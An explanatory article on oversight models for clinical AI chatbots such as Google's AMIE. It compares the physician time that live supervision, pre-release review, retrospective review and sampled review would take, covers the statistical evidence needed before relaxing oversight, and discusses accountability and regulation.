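In *Towards safe clinical conversational artificial intelligence*, Graham, Auger and colleagues expect clinicians to step back in three phases as evidence builds up. At first, clinicians are "in the loop", approving each plan and keeping responsibility for it. Later they are "on the loop", overseeing a system that does some things automatically within set limits. Eventually they might be "off the loop", which the researchers say would require substantial evidence of safety and careful thought about who is accountable.

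A clinic has at least four options, which take very different amounts of physician time. The table is based on 20-minute chats, five minutes for a physician to read each one, and a sample of one chat in 20.

| Oversight | Physician time for 1,000 chats | When the physician can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Watching live | 333 hours | During the chat |
| Review before release | 83 hours | Before the patient gets any advice |
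| Review of every chat afterward | 83 hours | After the patient has the advice |
| Review of a sample | 4 hours | Afterward, and only for chats in the sample |

Live supervision would cost even more than this if it included the setup help and debriefs that the Boston patients had. Brodeur and colleagues call it resource intensive but think it can serve as a gold standard for overseeing what a chatbot tells patients. Its particular strength is that someone is there if a patient describes an emergency.

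A clinic that stopped having physicians watch the chats would need evidence that AMIE recognizes emergencies, which the Boston study doesn't provide. To rule out AMIE missing more than one emergency in 20, researchers would need to see it recognize 59 real emergencies in a row. If 2% of patients had an emergency, that would take about 3,000 chats, all with a physician watching. An emergency department would supply the cases much faster, and its staff could step in at once.

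Once a clinic has that evidence, it could let AMIE take histories alone and have a physician approve the advice before the patient sees it, as Google did in its physician-oversight study with actors. This takes about a quarter of the physician time in the example, but patients have to wait for the advice. If the woman with the cough chats with AMIE at 10 p.m., she might not hear about her blood pressure tablet until the next morning.

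Researchers could measure how often the reviewing physicians change AMIE's advice and how much harm those changes prevent, which would show whether the review is still needed. A low rate of changes could mean that the advice is good or that busy physicians have stopped reading it closely. To find out which, researchers could slip a few known mistakes into the queue and count how many the physicians catch.

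Reviewing chats afterward takes physicians just as much reading, but they can do it at a quiet time and patients don't have to wait. Included Health has tried this with its own AI assistant, separately from the trial with Google. In a seven-week pilot, the company gave the assistant to half of its patients and manually reviewed every clinical interaction daily (Included Health, 2026). The assistant sorted questions into standard, high-risk and emergency, and passed riskier ones to clinicians. Unnecessary handoffs for standard questions fell by 65%. The company reports a high level of safety, but its announcement gives no count of errors or harms.

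Before cutting physician review back to a sample of chats, a clinic would want to know what happened to patients afterward, as well as whether the transcripts looked fine. Sampling finds common faults more reliably than rare ones. If physicians check 50 chats a week and one chat in 100 has a serious mistake, they have about a 39% chance of seeing such a mistake in a given week. If one chat in 1,000 has one, the chance is about 5%.

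Oversight could also loosen according to the number of patients. Suppose that an AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, and that the clinic sets three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
2. From there to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions after the AI has made them.
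3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

If the physicians found no serious mistakes in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, based on the rule of three. With none in 500 patients, that upper bound would fall to 0.6%.

The number of patients seen would be a poor basis for relaxing physician oversight of AMIE, which takes almost any new complaint, because 500 chats might include only a handful of patients with chest pain. It might be acceptable for an AI limited to a few acne treatments. Any patient count also has to come with a limit on mistakes. Reaching 100 patients would not justify less oversight if physicians had to correct ten of the prescriptions.

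The amount of oversight could also depend on the patient's symptoms. Brodeur and colleagues expect studies with continued physician oversight to show which kinds of case AI could handle with less supervision. A clinic could then, for example, have physicians approve the advice for chest pain but check only a sample of the chats about rashes.

Lighter oversight also makes it less clear who is responsible for a mistake. A physician who approves a plan is accountable for it. If AMIE had told the woman to keep taking her tablet and nobody had read the chat, the responsibility might fall on the clinic, Google or the physician who was supposed to check the sample. Tzortziou Brown wants this settled before the NHS brings in such tools.

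Graham and colleagues, writing after the Boston preprint appeared, note that medical device rules predate language models and that British, European and American regulators are working on new ones. They expect the new rules to cover software updates and monitoring of performance over time. For a system like AMIE, the rules would need to specify how much checking must be repeated when the model changes. A clinic that had moved to checking only a sample while using Gemini 2.5 Pro would have little evidence about Flash when it switched.
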